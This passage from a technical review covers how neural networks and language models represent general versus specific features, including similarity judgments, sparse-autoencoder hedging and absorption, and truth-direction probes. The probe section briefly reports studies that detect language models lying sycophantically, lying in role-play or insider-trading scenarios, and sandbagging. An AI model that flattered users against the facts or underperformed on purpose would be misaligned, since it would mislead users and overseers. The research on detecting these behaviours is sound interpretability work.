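| distances in ResNet-50, an image classifier | 55.0% | 84.0% |

GPT-4o's ratings predicted human behaviour better than people's own ratings did, probably because most pairs had only one or two human ratings, which made the human space noisy. The advantage nearly disappeared in the version with more weights and dimensions. These results come from GPT-4o's answers, and its internal activity could have a different geometry.

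A model trained only on text also had difficulty with hue. In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave the language model LLaMA3-70B written descriptions of objects and recorded its internal representation of each object as it predicted the matching word. Similarities between these representations predicted 52.4% of people's odd-one-out choices for pictures of the objects. Older word vectors predicted 43.5%, and disagreement among people limited the achievable score to 67.7%. The model did worst when people seemed to have chosen by colour or texture.

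A model can fail on colour because it gives colour information too little weight or because it lacks the information, and changing the weights can fix only the first problem. GPT-4o's correlation for hue rose from 0.32 with eight dimensions to 0.80 with ten, so the information was there but had too little weight to appear among the first eight. Xu and colleagues tried to predict human-derived dimensions from LLaMA3's activity by linear regression, which fits its own weights. The largest errors were still for colour, followed by texture and shape. Much of this information was therefore missing from the model's activity, or at least not available to a linear readout.

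### Features that fewer items share

In the linear network of Saxe and colleagues, a category with more members forms a stronger mode. Human judgments show a seemingly opposite effect, called the size principle, in which a feature contributes more to similarity when fewer items have it. For example, two animals that both have a pouch seem more alike than two that both have eyes.

The principle follows from the Bayesian account of generalization by Tenenbaum and Griffiths. Suppose someone learns that a canary has some unfamiliar property and considers a set $h$ of items that might all have it. If the canary is a random example from that set, the chance of drawing it was $1/|h|$, where $|h|$ is the number of items in the set. Smaller sets therefore make the observation more likely. If all the sets were equally plausible beforehand, and each feature defines one set, the features should have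 weights

$$w_k \propto \frac{1}{|h_k|}.$$

Peterson and Griffiths (2017), in *Evidence for the size principle in semantic and perceptual domains*, tested the size principle by fitting non-negative feature weights to similarity ratings and comparing each feature's weight with its size. Using features that people had listed for 15 categories of words, such as birds and tools, they found an average correlation of −0.43 between the logarithms of weight and size. The average was −0.63 for 17 smaller sets of ratings, but some of those fits had only two or three features with positive weights, and a correlation between two points is always 1 or −1. For pictures, with features from an image network, it was about −0.42. Peterson and Griffiths suggest that the size principle may account for part of the improvement from refitting network features.

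The exact form of the rule is less certain. The line was fitted after both logarithms were standardized, so its slope equals their correlation and can't distinguish weights proportional to $1/|h|$ from weights proportional to, say, $1/\sqrt{|h|}$.

The linear network turns out to have a size principle of its own. If a category has $K_o$ members that share $K_f$ features, and no other category overlaps with it, its contribution to the similarity of two members is

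| Model | Contribution to similarity |
|---|---|
| raw features, equal weights | $K_f$ |
| raw features, size principle | $K_f/K_o$ |
| hidden layer of the trained linear network | $\sqrt{K_f/K_o}$ |

A larger category has a stronger mode, but the network spreads that strength over more items, so each pair of members gets less of it. For the canary, salmon, oak and rose, the size principle gives the animal–plant dimension a weight of 50%, which is between its weights in the raw features (60%) and the trained network (46%).

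The principle is therefore compatible with the idea that features gain weight by varying together. The principle concerns how many items have a feature, while feature correlation concerns how many other features vary with it. In the second and third rows of the table, adding covarying features increases similarity.

Fitted weights are a poor way to study the effect of correlation directly. If exactly the same animals have wings and feathers, only the sum of the two weights affects the predictions. The fit may then give all the weight to wings and none to feathers, even if people consider both. In the fits by Peterson and Griffiths, only about a quarter of the features that people had listed and about 4% of the network's features received any weight. They give redundancy between features as one possible reason.

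Those listed features also show that a fixed basis can do very well if people supply it. They explained 68% to 94% of the variance in the ratings for the 15 word categories, about as much as the reliability of the ratings allowed. Some of this may be overfitting, since each fit had 43 to 97 positive weights for a few hundred word pairs. Learned features predict similarity better than pixels do, but they may not predict it better than a good list of properties.

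### When a better fit favours the wrong model

Refitting makes it harder to tell which of two models is right when their features are correlated. Suppose people judged the similarity of animals by height alone, and height and body weight had a correlation of 0.97. A model with only body weight would still explain about 89% of the variance in their judgments.

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *No Universal Winner in Model Selection*, simulated brain recordings, so they knew which features had produced the data. They compared the true model with a rival in which some of the true features were replaced by others that had the same correlations with the remaining features. Refitting the weights improved both models' predictions but did not consistently make it easier to identify the true model. If two networks predict human similarity judgments well after refitting, researchers can conclude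 that both contain the relevant information, but not that either organizes it as people do.

Comparing similarities without refitting has a different weakness. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026), in *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses*, describe four neurons that respond to directions around a circle. Their preferred directions are 90 degrees apart, and each neuron's activity is the cosine of the angle between its preferred direction and the stimulus, or zero if the cosine is negative. Turning all four preferred directions by the same amount changes the distances between stimuli:

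| Preferred directions | Squared distance, north and east | Squared distance, north and south |
|---|---|---|
| north, east, south, west | 2 | 2 |
| halfway between those | 1 | 2 |

In the first arrangement, each of the four stimuli activates just one neuron, a different one for each, so they are all equally far apart. In the second, north and east share a neuron and are closer together than north and south. A linear readout can recover any direction perfectly from either arrangement, so both are equally useful for any task that treats all directions alike. Fitting a full matrix can make the first arrangement match the second, but fitting one weight per neuron can't, because no neuron in the first responds to more than one stimulus and all the products in the formula are zero.

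Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth also found that randomness in training can make preferred directions drift, which changes a network's similarity table without changing its performance. In their example, the ambiguity shrinks as neurons are added. The similarity of north and east, as a fraction of each stimulus's similarity to itself, can be anything from 0 to 0.5 with four neurons, but only from about 0.25 to 0.35 with eight. The ambiguity also matters less when a task gives some directions a special role, as reading does for upright letters, because turning the preferred directions can then affect performance.

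## What does a sparse autoencoder find when features occur together?

A sparse autoencoder splits a network's activity into many directions without anyone naming the features in advance. When features occur together, it may return one direction for the whole group, one for each feature, or directions that mix them. The result depends partly on how large and how sparse the researcher makes the autoencoder, so a general direction in its output doesn't always correspond to a general dimension in the network.

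### Rebuilding activity from a few latents

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that takes the activity $h$ of one layer of the network under study and tries to reproduce it. Its hidden units, called latents, usually far outnumber the entries in $h$, but only a few are active at once. This makes it a natural tool for undoing superposition. A standard version calculates

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(E(h-b)+c\right), \qquad \hat h = Dz + b,$$

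and training minimizes

$$\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_j z_j.$$

The encoder $E$ determines when each latent is active and how strongly. Each column of the decoder $D$ is the direction that one latent adds to the reconstruction, and $b$ and $c$ are learned constants. The last term penalizes activity. Researchers usually keep the decoder columns at length one, since longer columns would allow weaker activity and so a smaller penalty. TopK versions drop the penalty and keep only the $K$ most active latents. L0 is the average number of active latents.

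Researchers want one latent for each feature the network represents, but the loss measures only reconstruction and sparsity. Suppose two features have perpendicular directions of length one and always occur together at a strength of 1. A single latent pointing halfway between them reconstructs both with an activity of √2, or about 1.41, while two separate latents have a total activity of 2. Merging is reasonable here because nothing in the data could separate the features. It is more of a problem when the features occur together only some of the time.

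### One latent for two features

Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, show that an SAE with too few latents mixes correlated features, an effect they call hedging. The simplest case has one latent and two features: a parent, such as "animal", and a child, such as "bird", that never occurs without the parent. The parent occurs alone with probability $p_a$, and both occur together with probability $p_b$.

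Suppose the latent uses the same direction for reading and writing, at an angle $\theta$ from the parent's direction toward the child's. It rebuilds only the part of the activity that lies along this direction, so the best direction captures the most squared length on average:

$$p_a\cos^2\theta + p_b(\cos\theta+\sin\theta)^2.$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\tan 2\theta = \frac{2p_b}{p_a}.$$

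This is the leading principal component of the activity, calculated without subtracting the mean. The table compares the average squared error at the best angle with the error for a latent that points at the parent (0°) or at the sum of the two features (45°).

| $p_a$ | $p_b$ | best angle | error, parent | error, best angle | error, sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.05 | 13.3° | 0.050 | 0.038 | 0.100 |
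| 0.30 | 0.10 | 16.8° | 0.100 | 0.070 | 0.150 |
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 31.7° | 0.200 | 0.076 | 0.100 |
| 0.10 | 0.30 | 40.3° | 0.300 | 0.046 | 0.050 |

When the parent, "animal", is equally likely to occur with and without the child, "bird", the best angle for the latent is 31.7°, between "animal" at 0° and "animal and bird" at 45°. A latent for "animal" alone would have 2.6 times the error. The best angle falls as the child becomes rarer, but it reaches zero only if the child never occurs. A sparsity penalty hardly changes the best angle, because the latent is active on the same inputs with or without the penalty.

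The first row uses the probabilities from an experiment by Chanin and colleagues. Their trained latent contained about a quarter as much of the child feature as of the parent feature, close to the predicted ratio of 0.24.

They also tried features that weren't in a hierarchy. In all four versions below, the first feature was present a quarter of the time.

| Relation | chance of second feature when first is present | when first is absent | what the single latent learned |
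|---|---|---|---|
| independent | 0.2 | 0.2 | first feature only |
| hierarchical | 0.2 | 0 | first feature plus some of the second |
| positively correlated | 0.2 | 0.1 | the same, if the charge for activity was low |
| anticorrelated | 0.1 | 0.2 | first feature minus some of the second |

A simple calculation explains the signs. If the latent switches on whenever the first feature is present, the best amount of the second feature to add is the probability of the second feature when the first is present minus its probability when the first is absent. This difference is zero for independent features, 0.1 for positively correlated ones and −0.1 for anticorrelated ones. The constant $b$ supplies the rest, and in the independent case it had learned 0.2 of the second feature.

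Increasing the sparsity penalty removed the mixing only for positively correlated features. When features are positively correlated, a latent that responds to both is sometimes active when only the second is present, and the penalty discourages this extra activity. The penalty doesn't help in a hierarchy, because the second feature never occurs alone, or with anticorrelated features, because a negative component never makes a latent more active. Adding a second latent removed the mixing for both correlated and anticorrelated features.

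### Hedging in language models

Chanin and colleagues looked for hedging indirectly in language models, whose true features are unknown. If existing latents contain parts of features that have no latent of their own, adding latents should remove those parts from the existing ones. They trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2b, a small model from Google, added 64 latents to a copy of each, and trained both versions further on the same text. They then measured how far the old decoder directions had moved along the new ones, and subtracted the movement along 64 random directions.

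The movement was much larger in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer, but it was still above zero at 65,536. The trend with width is better evidence than the remaining movement at the largest size. Activity varies more along learned directions than random ones, so ordinary drift during training could produce a value above zero.

In one example, a latent added to an SAE with 8,192 latents came to respond to stylesheets linked from web pages. The old latent that lost the most of the new latent's direction responded to "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly for linking stylesheets.

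An SAE can also mix features when too few latents are allowed to be active, even if it has as many latents as there are features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) tested this in *Sparse but Wrong* with five features, an average of two present at a time, and the first correlated with each of the others. With an L0 of 2, the SAE recovered all five. With an L0 of 1.8, it moved away from the correct solution even when training started there. The latent for each of the other four features gained some of the first feature but none of the remaining three.

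In a larger test with 50 features, an average of 11 were present. At an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had a squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for an SAE built from the true features. Researchers often compare SAEs by their reconstruction error at a given L0, which here would favour the trained SAE over the correct one. Setting L0 too high also produced mixed latents, though many other latents remained correct.

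Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest detecting these mixtures by measuring the average similarity between decoder directions, because latents that contain pieces of the same features point in more similar directions. In the artificial data, this similarity was lowest at the true L0. In Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b, it rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. Single latents or small groups of them were also best at identifying known concepts at an L0 of about 200. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100. The measure is better for ruling out low values than for finding an exact optimum, since some of the similarity curves are nearly flat above 200.

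### When a specific latent takes over

An SAE with enough latents for both parent and child features can make a different error. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found a latent in a Gemma-2-2b SAE that seemed to represent "starts with S". It was active on most words beginning with S but not on "short". A more specific latent was active on that word instead and had absorbed the general feature.

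Shi and colleagues present the reason as a family of solutions with a parameter $\delta$ between 0 and 1. Let $w_1$ be the direction for "starts with S" and $w_2$ the direction for "short", perpendicular and of length one. The encoder and decoder directions are

| | encoder | decoder |
|---|---|---|
| general latent | $w_1-\delta w_2$ | $w_1$ |
| specific latent | $w_2$ | $w_2+\delta w_1$ |

For a word such as "sun", only the general latent is active. For "short", the activity is $w_1+w_2$, the general latent has an activity of $1-\delta$, and the specific one has an activity of 1. The reconstruction is perfect for any $\delta$, but the total activity for "short" is $2-\delta$. The sparsity penalty therefore favours $\delta=1$, where the general latent is inactive on "short". If the decoder columns are kept at length one, the total becomes $1-\delta+\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$, which still falls from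 2 to 1.41 as $\delta$ rises from 0 to 1.

In the real SAE, the latent for "short" pointed only slightly in the "starts with S" direction, with a cosine of 0.12, about a fifth of the general latent's. But it was about five times as active on "short" as the general latent was on other words, so it added a similar amount of that direction. Switching off the "short" latent strongly reduced the model's preference for S as the first letter. Switching it off had almost no effect when the researchers had already removed the "starts with S" part of its direction.

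Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, and more of it in wider and sparser ones. They measured it only for first-letter features, using thresholds they chose by inspection. The general latents were most accurate at an L0 of roughly 25 to 100, well below the 200 that suited a broader set of concepts in the later study. This may be because the two studies used different SAEs, but the best L0 may also depend on the feature.

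A wider SAE can also divide a general latent into several specific ones, which is called splitting. One SAE had separate latents for words starting with "L" and "l". Such a split can be useful and may match a distinction the model makes, but it doesn't have to. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Makelov and colleagues in which the data came from two round clusters in 100 dimensions and had only two true features. A random dictionary of 1,000 latents had a lower combined loss than the best dictionary of two.

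Sparsity also encourages composite latents when two factors often occur together, as *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes. An SAE might learn a latent for "red triangle" in addition to those for "red" and "triangle", because activating one latent is sparser than activating two. Training a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first can split some composites. In one case, it split a latent for Einstein into parts such as "German", "physicist" and "starts with E".

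Hedging and absorption respond to width in opposite ways, so changing the width alone can't remove both.

| | hedging | absorption |
|---|---|---|
| source of the incentive | reconstruction error | sparsity |
| relation between features | any correlation | one feature implies the other |
| worse when the SAE is | narrower | wider or sparser |
| effect on the general latent | encoder and decoder both include some of the child | encoder excludes the child, decoder stays correct |

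Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, calculate when one general direction is cheaper than several specific ones. They give each child, such as "apple" or "pear", the direction $v+\alpha r_i$, where $v$ is the direction for "fruit" and $r_i$ is perpendicular to it and to the other $r_j$. If $k$ children are present and each active latent costs a fixed amount $\lambda$, separate latents cost $\lambda k$. A single latent for $v$ costs $\lambda$ plus an error of $\alpha^2k$, so it is cheaper when

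$$\lambda > \frac{\alpha^2k}{k-1}.$$

With two children present, the threshold is $2\alpha^2$, and with five it is $1.25\alpha^2$. If only one is present, the general latent is never cheaper. So even with the same features and the same $\lambda$, the cheaper description can change with how many related features tend to occur at once. (Zhang and colleagues call this outcome absorption too, although here the general direction replaces the specific ones.)

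TopK SAEs trained on artificial data switched close to the predicted point in 12 of 16 settings. The evidence from a real model, Pythia-160m, is less direct. A measure of how closely decoder directions matched general and specific word meanings followed the predicted order in new families of words. The researchers had adopted this measure after finding that their preregistered one depended mainly on family size.

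### Balancing the two errors

Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption by arranging latents in nested groups, each of which has to reconstruct the activity on its own. If the "starts with S" latent is in the smallest group and the "short" latent is not, that group's error increases when the "starts with S" latent doesn't fire on "short". But the smallest group is in effect a very narrow SAE, so its latents mix in parts of other correlated features, which is called hedging.

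Hedging adds some of the child feature to the parent's encoder, and absorption subtracts some. In the hedging paper, Chanin and colleagues adjusted how much each group's error counts so that the two effects roughly cancel. With one parent and three equally common children, giving the inner group's error a weight of 0.25 recovered the features almost perfectly. When the children had different frequencies, no single weight worked for all of them.

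They also trained such SAEs on Gemma-2-2b, with five groups ranging from 128 to 32,768 latents. When they weighted each group's error about 0.75 times as much as the next larger group's, the SAEs did better than both ordinary and standard matryoshka SAEs on sparse probing, splitting and one test of whether concepts had separate latents, and absorption stayed low. On a second test of separation, which should have measured much the same thing, SAEs with higher weights for the inner groups did better, and the researchers couldn't explain why.

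Another proposal, *C$^{2}$R* (2026), penalizes an SAE for spreading one feature over several latents. It treats splitting and absorption as degrees of the same error, in which one latent's direction turns toward another's.

### Extracting dimensions from similarities

Researchers can also look for dimensions in a table of similarities between items. Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity-Based Representation Factorization for Revealing Interpretable Dimensions in Representational Data*, approximate the table $S$ as

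$$S \approx WW^\top, \qquad W \ge 0,$$

where each row of $W$ describes an item and each column is a dimension. This is similar to additive clustering, but with graded membership, and it likewise can't distinguish features that always occur together.

It also has a width setting, the number of columns. Too few columns can merge distinct factors, and too many can split a factor or fit noise. Mahner and colleagues choose the number that best predicts similarities left out of the fitting. In simulations, this approach found the true number more accurately than two standard methods, and the dimensions were accurate unless they overlapped heavily.

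The method was also better than representational similarity analysis at detecting known dimensions in noisy data, especially those that contributed little variance. Similarity analysis mainly reflects the dimensions that contribute more. The advantage remained when the dimensions were correlated. But these simulations gave the method the correct number of dimensions, which a researcher with real data wouldn't know.

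The chosen number of dimensions ranged from 2 to 268 across seven sets of behavioural, brain and network data, and repeated runs found much the same dimensions. In a further test, 35 dimensions predicted 63.97% of people's odd-one-out choices, while an earlier model with 66 dimensions predicted 64.12%. Behavioural data alone therefore give little basis for choosing between a coarser description and one with almost twice as many dimensions.

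### One very large direction

Some language models have a few extremely large activity values, often at the first word of a text. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) found that these values can put 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers along the first principal component. This dimension's large weight comes from those few values rather than from many features varying together.

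A TopK SAE can reconstruct a direction $v$ with one latent or with several. For example, latents pointing along $(v+r)/\sqrt2$ and $(v-r)/\sqrt2$ produce $v$ when their activations are equal, because the $r$ parts cancel. Any $r$ perpendicular to $v$ works, so separate training runs find different latents. Removing one latent from the pair leaves the other's $r$ part uncancelled in the reconstruction, which makes the removed latent look important to the model.

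In five strongly affected models, between 43 and 48 of the 50 latents whose removal did the most damage had no close match in another run, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 latents chosen at random. The direction also accounted for so much of the variance that errors elsewhere barely affected the total. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the SAE explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the first component unexplained.

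Delisle and Tan removed the component before training and added it back to the reconstruction. In the affected models, the share of the top 50 latents that reappeared in another run rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. Penalizing latent activity also worked, raising the share in GPT-2 from 6.4% to 94.9%. It worked because two partly aligned latents need a total activity of 1.41 to produce what one aligned latent produces with an activity of 1.

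Two Gemma models, including the one used for most of the hedging and absorption experiments, didn't have this problem. Their top latents were reproducible even without removing the component. Removing it also didn't make whole dictionaries much more reproducible. Only about 44% to 68% of all latents reappeared in another run, with or without the component.

### What a general latent is evidence for

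A general latent is better evidence of a general dimension in the network if it still appears when the SAE's width, L0 and random starting point change. If it appears only in narrow or very sparse SAEs, the limits on the SAE are a likely explanation. But the network itself may merge correlated features, as the small networks of Elhage and colleagues did when they ran out of dimensions. Shi and colleagues point out that an SAE with a mixed latent that reproduced such a merger would describe the network correctly.

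The absence of a general latent is also weak evidence about what the network represents. Gemma-2-2b used a "starts with S" direction for "short" even though the latent for it did not activate. Shi and colleagues also describe work by Gerasimov and colleagues in which individual latents did not reappear across training runs, but the subspaces they spanned did. The network may therefore represent a group of related features consistently even if each SAE divides that group differently.

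The number of latents doesn't measure the weight of a dimension. Splitting a feature into ten latents leaves the distances between items in the network unchanged, and a single latent can account for most of the variance.

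## When does a probe find a general dimension and when a specific one?

A researcher chooses the feature a probe should detect, so they can train the probe in one setting and test it in another. For example, they might train a probe for truth on statements about cities and test it on statements about animals. If it succeeds, the network probably has a dimension that represents truth for both topics. If it fails, the network might lack such a dimension, or the probe might have combined it with another that is useful only for cities. Language models seem to have both general and specific dimensions for truth, and which of them a probe finds depends largely on its training data.

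### One label and two directions

Suppose a true statement shifts a network's activity by $a$ along a general direction $g$, and by $b$ along a direction $s$ specific to the setting. A false statement shifts it by the same amounts the other way. All these directions are perpendicular, and the activity also varies randomly along each with a standard deviation of 1.

The best linear probe for one setting points along $ag+bs$, the direction that separates the average true statement from the average false one. Its accuracy is

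$$\text{at home: } \Phi\left(\sqrt{a^2+b^2}\right), \qquad \text{in a new setting: } \Phi\left(\frac{a^2}{\sqrt{a^2+b^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a normally distributed value with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 is below $z$. For $a=1$ and $b=2$, the probe scores 98.7% at home and 67% in a new setting. A probe along $g$ alone would score 84% in both. The blended probe does worse in the new setting because $s$ contributes only noise there, but training on one setting gives it no reason to leave $s$ out.

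Averaging the differences between true and false statements over $n$ settings, each with its own specific direction, leaves the component along $g$ unchanged and divides each specific component by $n$. Accuracy in a new setting is then $\Phi\left(a^2/\sqrt{a^2+b^2/n}\right)$.

| Probe | Settings used in training | New setting |
|---|---|---|
| one setting | 98.7% | 67% |
| four settings | 92% | 76% |
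| forty settings | 85% | 83% |
| general direction only | 84% | 84% |
| four settings, network has no general direction ($a=0$) | 84% | 50% |

In the last row, the network has no general dimension, but the probe still scores 84% in all four training settings because its direction has a component along each specific direction. Good accuracy across many training settings is therefore weak evidence of a general dimension, much weaker than good accuracy in a setting left out of training.

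Probes from two different settings can look almost unrelated even though both contain the general direction. The cosine between them is $a^2/(a^2+b^2)$, which is 0.2 here.

### When the specific direction reverses

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, found a real case of this blending in LLaMA3-8B. They described the activity for a statement as

$$\hat{x} = \mu + \tau\, t_G + \tau p\, t_P,$$

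where $\mu$ is the average for the topic, $\tau$ is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and $p$ is 1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". The general direction $t_G$ always points from false to true. The polarity-sensitive direction $t_P$ does so for affirmative statements but points the other way for negated ones.

A probe trained only on affirmative statements finds $t_G+t_P$. If the two directions are perpendicular, its accuracy on negated statements depends on $\lVert t_G\rVert^2-\lVert t_P\rVert^2$. It performs at chance when the directions are equally strong, and below chance when $t_P$ is stronger. With the strengths from the worked example, it would classify only 9% of negated statements correctly. Training on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements cancels $t_P$ and leaves the general direction, $t_G$.

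The relative strength of the two directions changes from layer to layer. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, measured this change in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In layer 7, $t_P$ explained about 38% of the truth-related variance and $t_G$ about 10%. In layer 12, the layer that Bürger and colleagues studied in their own model, each explained about 33%, and by the middle layers $t_G$ was stronger. Probes trained on affirmative statements changed similarly, ranking nearly all the negated statements the wrong way round in layers 4 to 10 but correctly in the middle layers. The same training data can thus produce a specific probe in one layer and a fairly general one in another.

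Marks and Tegmark (2023) had suggested an explanation based on confounded labels in *The Geometry of Truth*. "Paris" and "France" are closely associated, but a statement linking them can be true ("Paris is in France") or false ("Paris is not in France"). LLaMA-2-70B's log probability for a statement correlated with truth at 0.85 for affirmative statements about cities and at −0.63 for negated ones. A probe trained only on the affirmative statements could therefore learn association instead of truth. Adding the opposite statements to the training data improved transfer, as this explanation predicts.

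A probe might also rely on wording. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) tested this by training classifiers on the words of Marks and Tegmark's statements instead of on network activity. Most of these classifiers transferred at close to chance, and the original probes did substantially better. A word-based classifier trained on "larger than" statements got every "smaller than" statement wrong, so a score far below chance can come from a reversed word cue as well as a reversed truth direction.

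### One truth direction or many?

Marks and Tegmark concluded that large models represent the truth of simple statements along a common direction. Bürger and colleagues concluded that the general direction is universal across several model families. Other researchers found that truth probes often fail outside their training domain. The worked example suggests how differences in training data could produce both results.

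In *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) found both general and specific dimensions in the same model. A probe trained only on TruthfulQA, a standard set of questions for testing truthfulness, scored 82% on that dataset and 54% on eight others. Probes trained on 41 datasets scored about 70% on the same eight, which came from types of task absent from the training data. Accuracy generally rose as the researchers added more tasks, but ten examples from each dataset worked about as well as 800. We would expect this if specific directions are the main obstacle, because more examples from the same setting don't stop a probe from relying on them.

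*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2025) reached the opposite conclusion from seven datasets of questions on general knowledge, biology and mathematics. Most pairs of probes had a cosine below 0.5. When the researchers forced the probes to use few units, most pairs shared less than 15% of those units. A probe trained on six datasets did much worse on the seventh than one trained on the seventh itself, and so did the best linear combination of probes trained separately on the six.

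These results rule out a single direction that fully accounts for accuracy in every setting, but they don't rule out a general direction alongside specific ones. In the worked example, training on six settings raises accuracy in a seventh to only 78%, compared with 98.7% for a probe trained there. No combination of the six probes can do better, because none of them contains the seventh setting's specific direction. Low overlap between sparse probes is also weak evidence against a general direction, because a sparse probe may use any of several units that carry the same information.

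The labels also differed. Marks and Tegmark labeled whether a statement was true, while Azizian and colleagues labeled whether the model's own answer was correct. Whether a model answers correctly also depends on how hard the question is, so these probes may have learned partly different things.

### The truthfulness spectrum

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, propose that general directions, specific directions and directions shared by only some domains all exist in the same model. Their main experiments used Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and five types of truth:

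- definitional, such as "A triangle has three sides"
- empirical, such as the boiling point of water
- logical, such as what follows from two premises
- fictional, such as "Peter Pan can fly"
- ethical, where the model's reply says whether an action is wrong

They added two kinds of lying. In the sycophantic cases, the model changed its answer to a science question to agree with a user who claimed to be an expert. In the expectation-inverted cases, the prompt asked the model to pretend to be dishonest, so true statements went against the request and counted as lies. Three earlier tests covered insider trading, deliberately poor performance (sandbagging) and lying while playing a role.

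The measure of performance was AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random honest example above a random dishonest one, where chance is 0.5. Every probe scored above 0.95 in its own domain, and probes for the five types of truth transferred well to one another. A probe trained on definitional truth, for example, scored 0.99 on empirical truth. But these probes scored only about 0.55 on the two added kinds of lying. The probe trained on expectation-inverted lying scored about 0.28 on the five types of truth, which is less surprising given that its labels reversed the usual relationship between truth and honesty. A single probe trained on all the domains did well on all of them.

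The joint probe learned from examples of every domain, so it could be a sum of specific directions with no general component, like the last row of the worked example's table. Ying and colleagues take it as confirmation that a domain-general direction exists, but the transfer among the five types of truth is better evidence, because each of those probes learned from only one type. A general direction that also covers sycophancy is less certain.

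The probes could easily detect truth in these activations, but it had little weight, and true and false examples were thoroughly mixed along the directions of greatest variance. Marks and Tegmark, by contrast, had chosen statements that differed in little besides truth, so the first two principal components in their plots separated true from false.

### Comparing probes by their scores

Ying and colleagues also tried to predict transfer from the directions of the probes. Ordinary cosines explained 56% of the variation in transfer. They did much better with a version that takes account of how the activity varies in the test domain:

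$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A,w_B)=\frac{w_A^\top\Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top\Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top\Sigma\, w_B}}.$$

Here $w_A$ and $w_B$ are the two probes' directions and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the test data. This measure, Mahalanobis cosine similarity, explained 98% of the variation. In the worked example, it raises the similarity of two probes from 0.2 to 0.45 because it gives little weight to differences along directions in which the activity hardly varies.

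The formula is exactly the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. If one probe classifies that data almost perfectly, a second probe whose scores closely follow the first's must do well too. The near-perfect prediction therefore doesn't explain why the probes agree, but it does show that ordinary cosines, which Azizian and colleagues relied on, can greatly understate how much two probes have in common.

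### Removing directions in stages

To find specific directions, Ying and colleagues first removed the shared ones. They used iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which trains a probe, deletes its direction from the activity and trains another on what remains. If $w$ is the probe's direction, scaled to length one, each step replaces the activity $x$ with

$$x' = x-(w\cdot x)\,w.$$

The result has no component along $w$, so the next probe has to use a perpendicular direction.

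They began by training probes on all the domains together, and extracted five directions. The first was 85% accurate on logical statements and 100% accurate on insider trading, with the other domains in between. They then removed directions shared by smaller groups of domains. (The main text lists 14 shared directions in all and an appendix 22.) Finally, they trained probes on each domain separately and extracted four more directions from each. These were accurate in their own domain, but most were close to chance elsewhere.

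Whether a probe finds a general or a specific direction depends partly on which directions the researcher has already projected out. The later stage gives good evidence of specific directions, since the probes still worked in their own domains after the shared directions were removed. The first stage has the same weakness as the joint probe, because a direction it finds may be only a sum of specific ones. In the worked example, after the direction learned from four settings is deleted, a new probe for any one of them is 96% accurate whether or not the network had a general direction to begin with. Finding five accurate joint directions makes a pure sum less likely, since each domain would have to contribute several specific directions. But Ying and colleagues found at least four in each domain, so a pure sum remains possible.

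### Erasing one kind of truth

A second method, least-squares concept erasure (LEACE), removes everything that a linear probe could use to predict a label $y$, while changing the activity as little as possible:

$$\text{minimize } \mathbb{E}\lVert x'-x\rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{Cov}(x',y)=0.$$

The constraint makes the average activity the same for true and false statements. Ying and colleagues erased one type of truth at a time, then trained new probes on the altered activity.

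Probes for the erased type fell to chance, while those for the other types stayed almost perfect in their own domains. This shows that the other types didn't depend on the erased directions, but they could still have overlapped with them. In the worked example, erasing one setting's label only lowers accuracy in another from 98.7% to 98.6%, even though both use $g$.

The effect on transfer was more informative. After an erasure, a probe might still work in some other domains but fail completely in the rest, depending on both the erased type and the training type. A single general direction plus one specific direction per domain wouldn't produce this pattern. Ying and colleagues fitted a model in which any group of domains could share a subspace, and the largest subspaces belonged to groups of three to six domains. But the fit penalized the total size of the subspaces, which favors one shared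 subspace over several specific ones, so the result is better evidence against a single universal direction than against fully specific ones.

### Training can change how much is shared

The same researchers compared chat models with the base models they were trained from. Probes trained on definitional, empirical, logical and fictional truth scored 0.74 on sycophantic lying in the base versions of two Llama models. In the chat versions, they scored 0.62 for the 70B model and 0.59 for the 8B model. Probe directions moved apart similarly in two Qwen models, but only with stronger regularization. Ying and colleagues suggest that this separation may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic, although they didn't test whether reversing it would reduce sycophancy.

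Instructions can have a similar effect without any training. Poulis and colleagues presented statements either alone or after a question asking whether they were correct. For simple facts, probes trained on the two versions were almost perpendicular. With the question, probes trained on two-step arithmetic also transferred better to facts, with an average AUROC of 0.96. But some probes still transferred poorly. One trained on statements about two cities scored only 0.57 on statements that required counting among five, while one trained on the five-city statements scored 0.82.

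### Spatial tasks with little in common

Spatial reasoning looks even more specific. In *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations*, An, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested small Qwen and Llama models on three families of tasks: combining relations such as "A is left of B", keeping track of a heading through a series of turns, and calculating a final position from a list of movements. They used sparse autoencoders to find latents that responded to spatial information. Only 12–18% of these latents overlapped across the task families.

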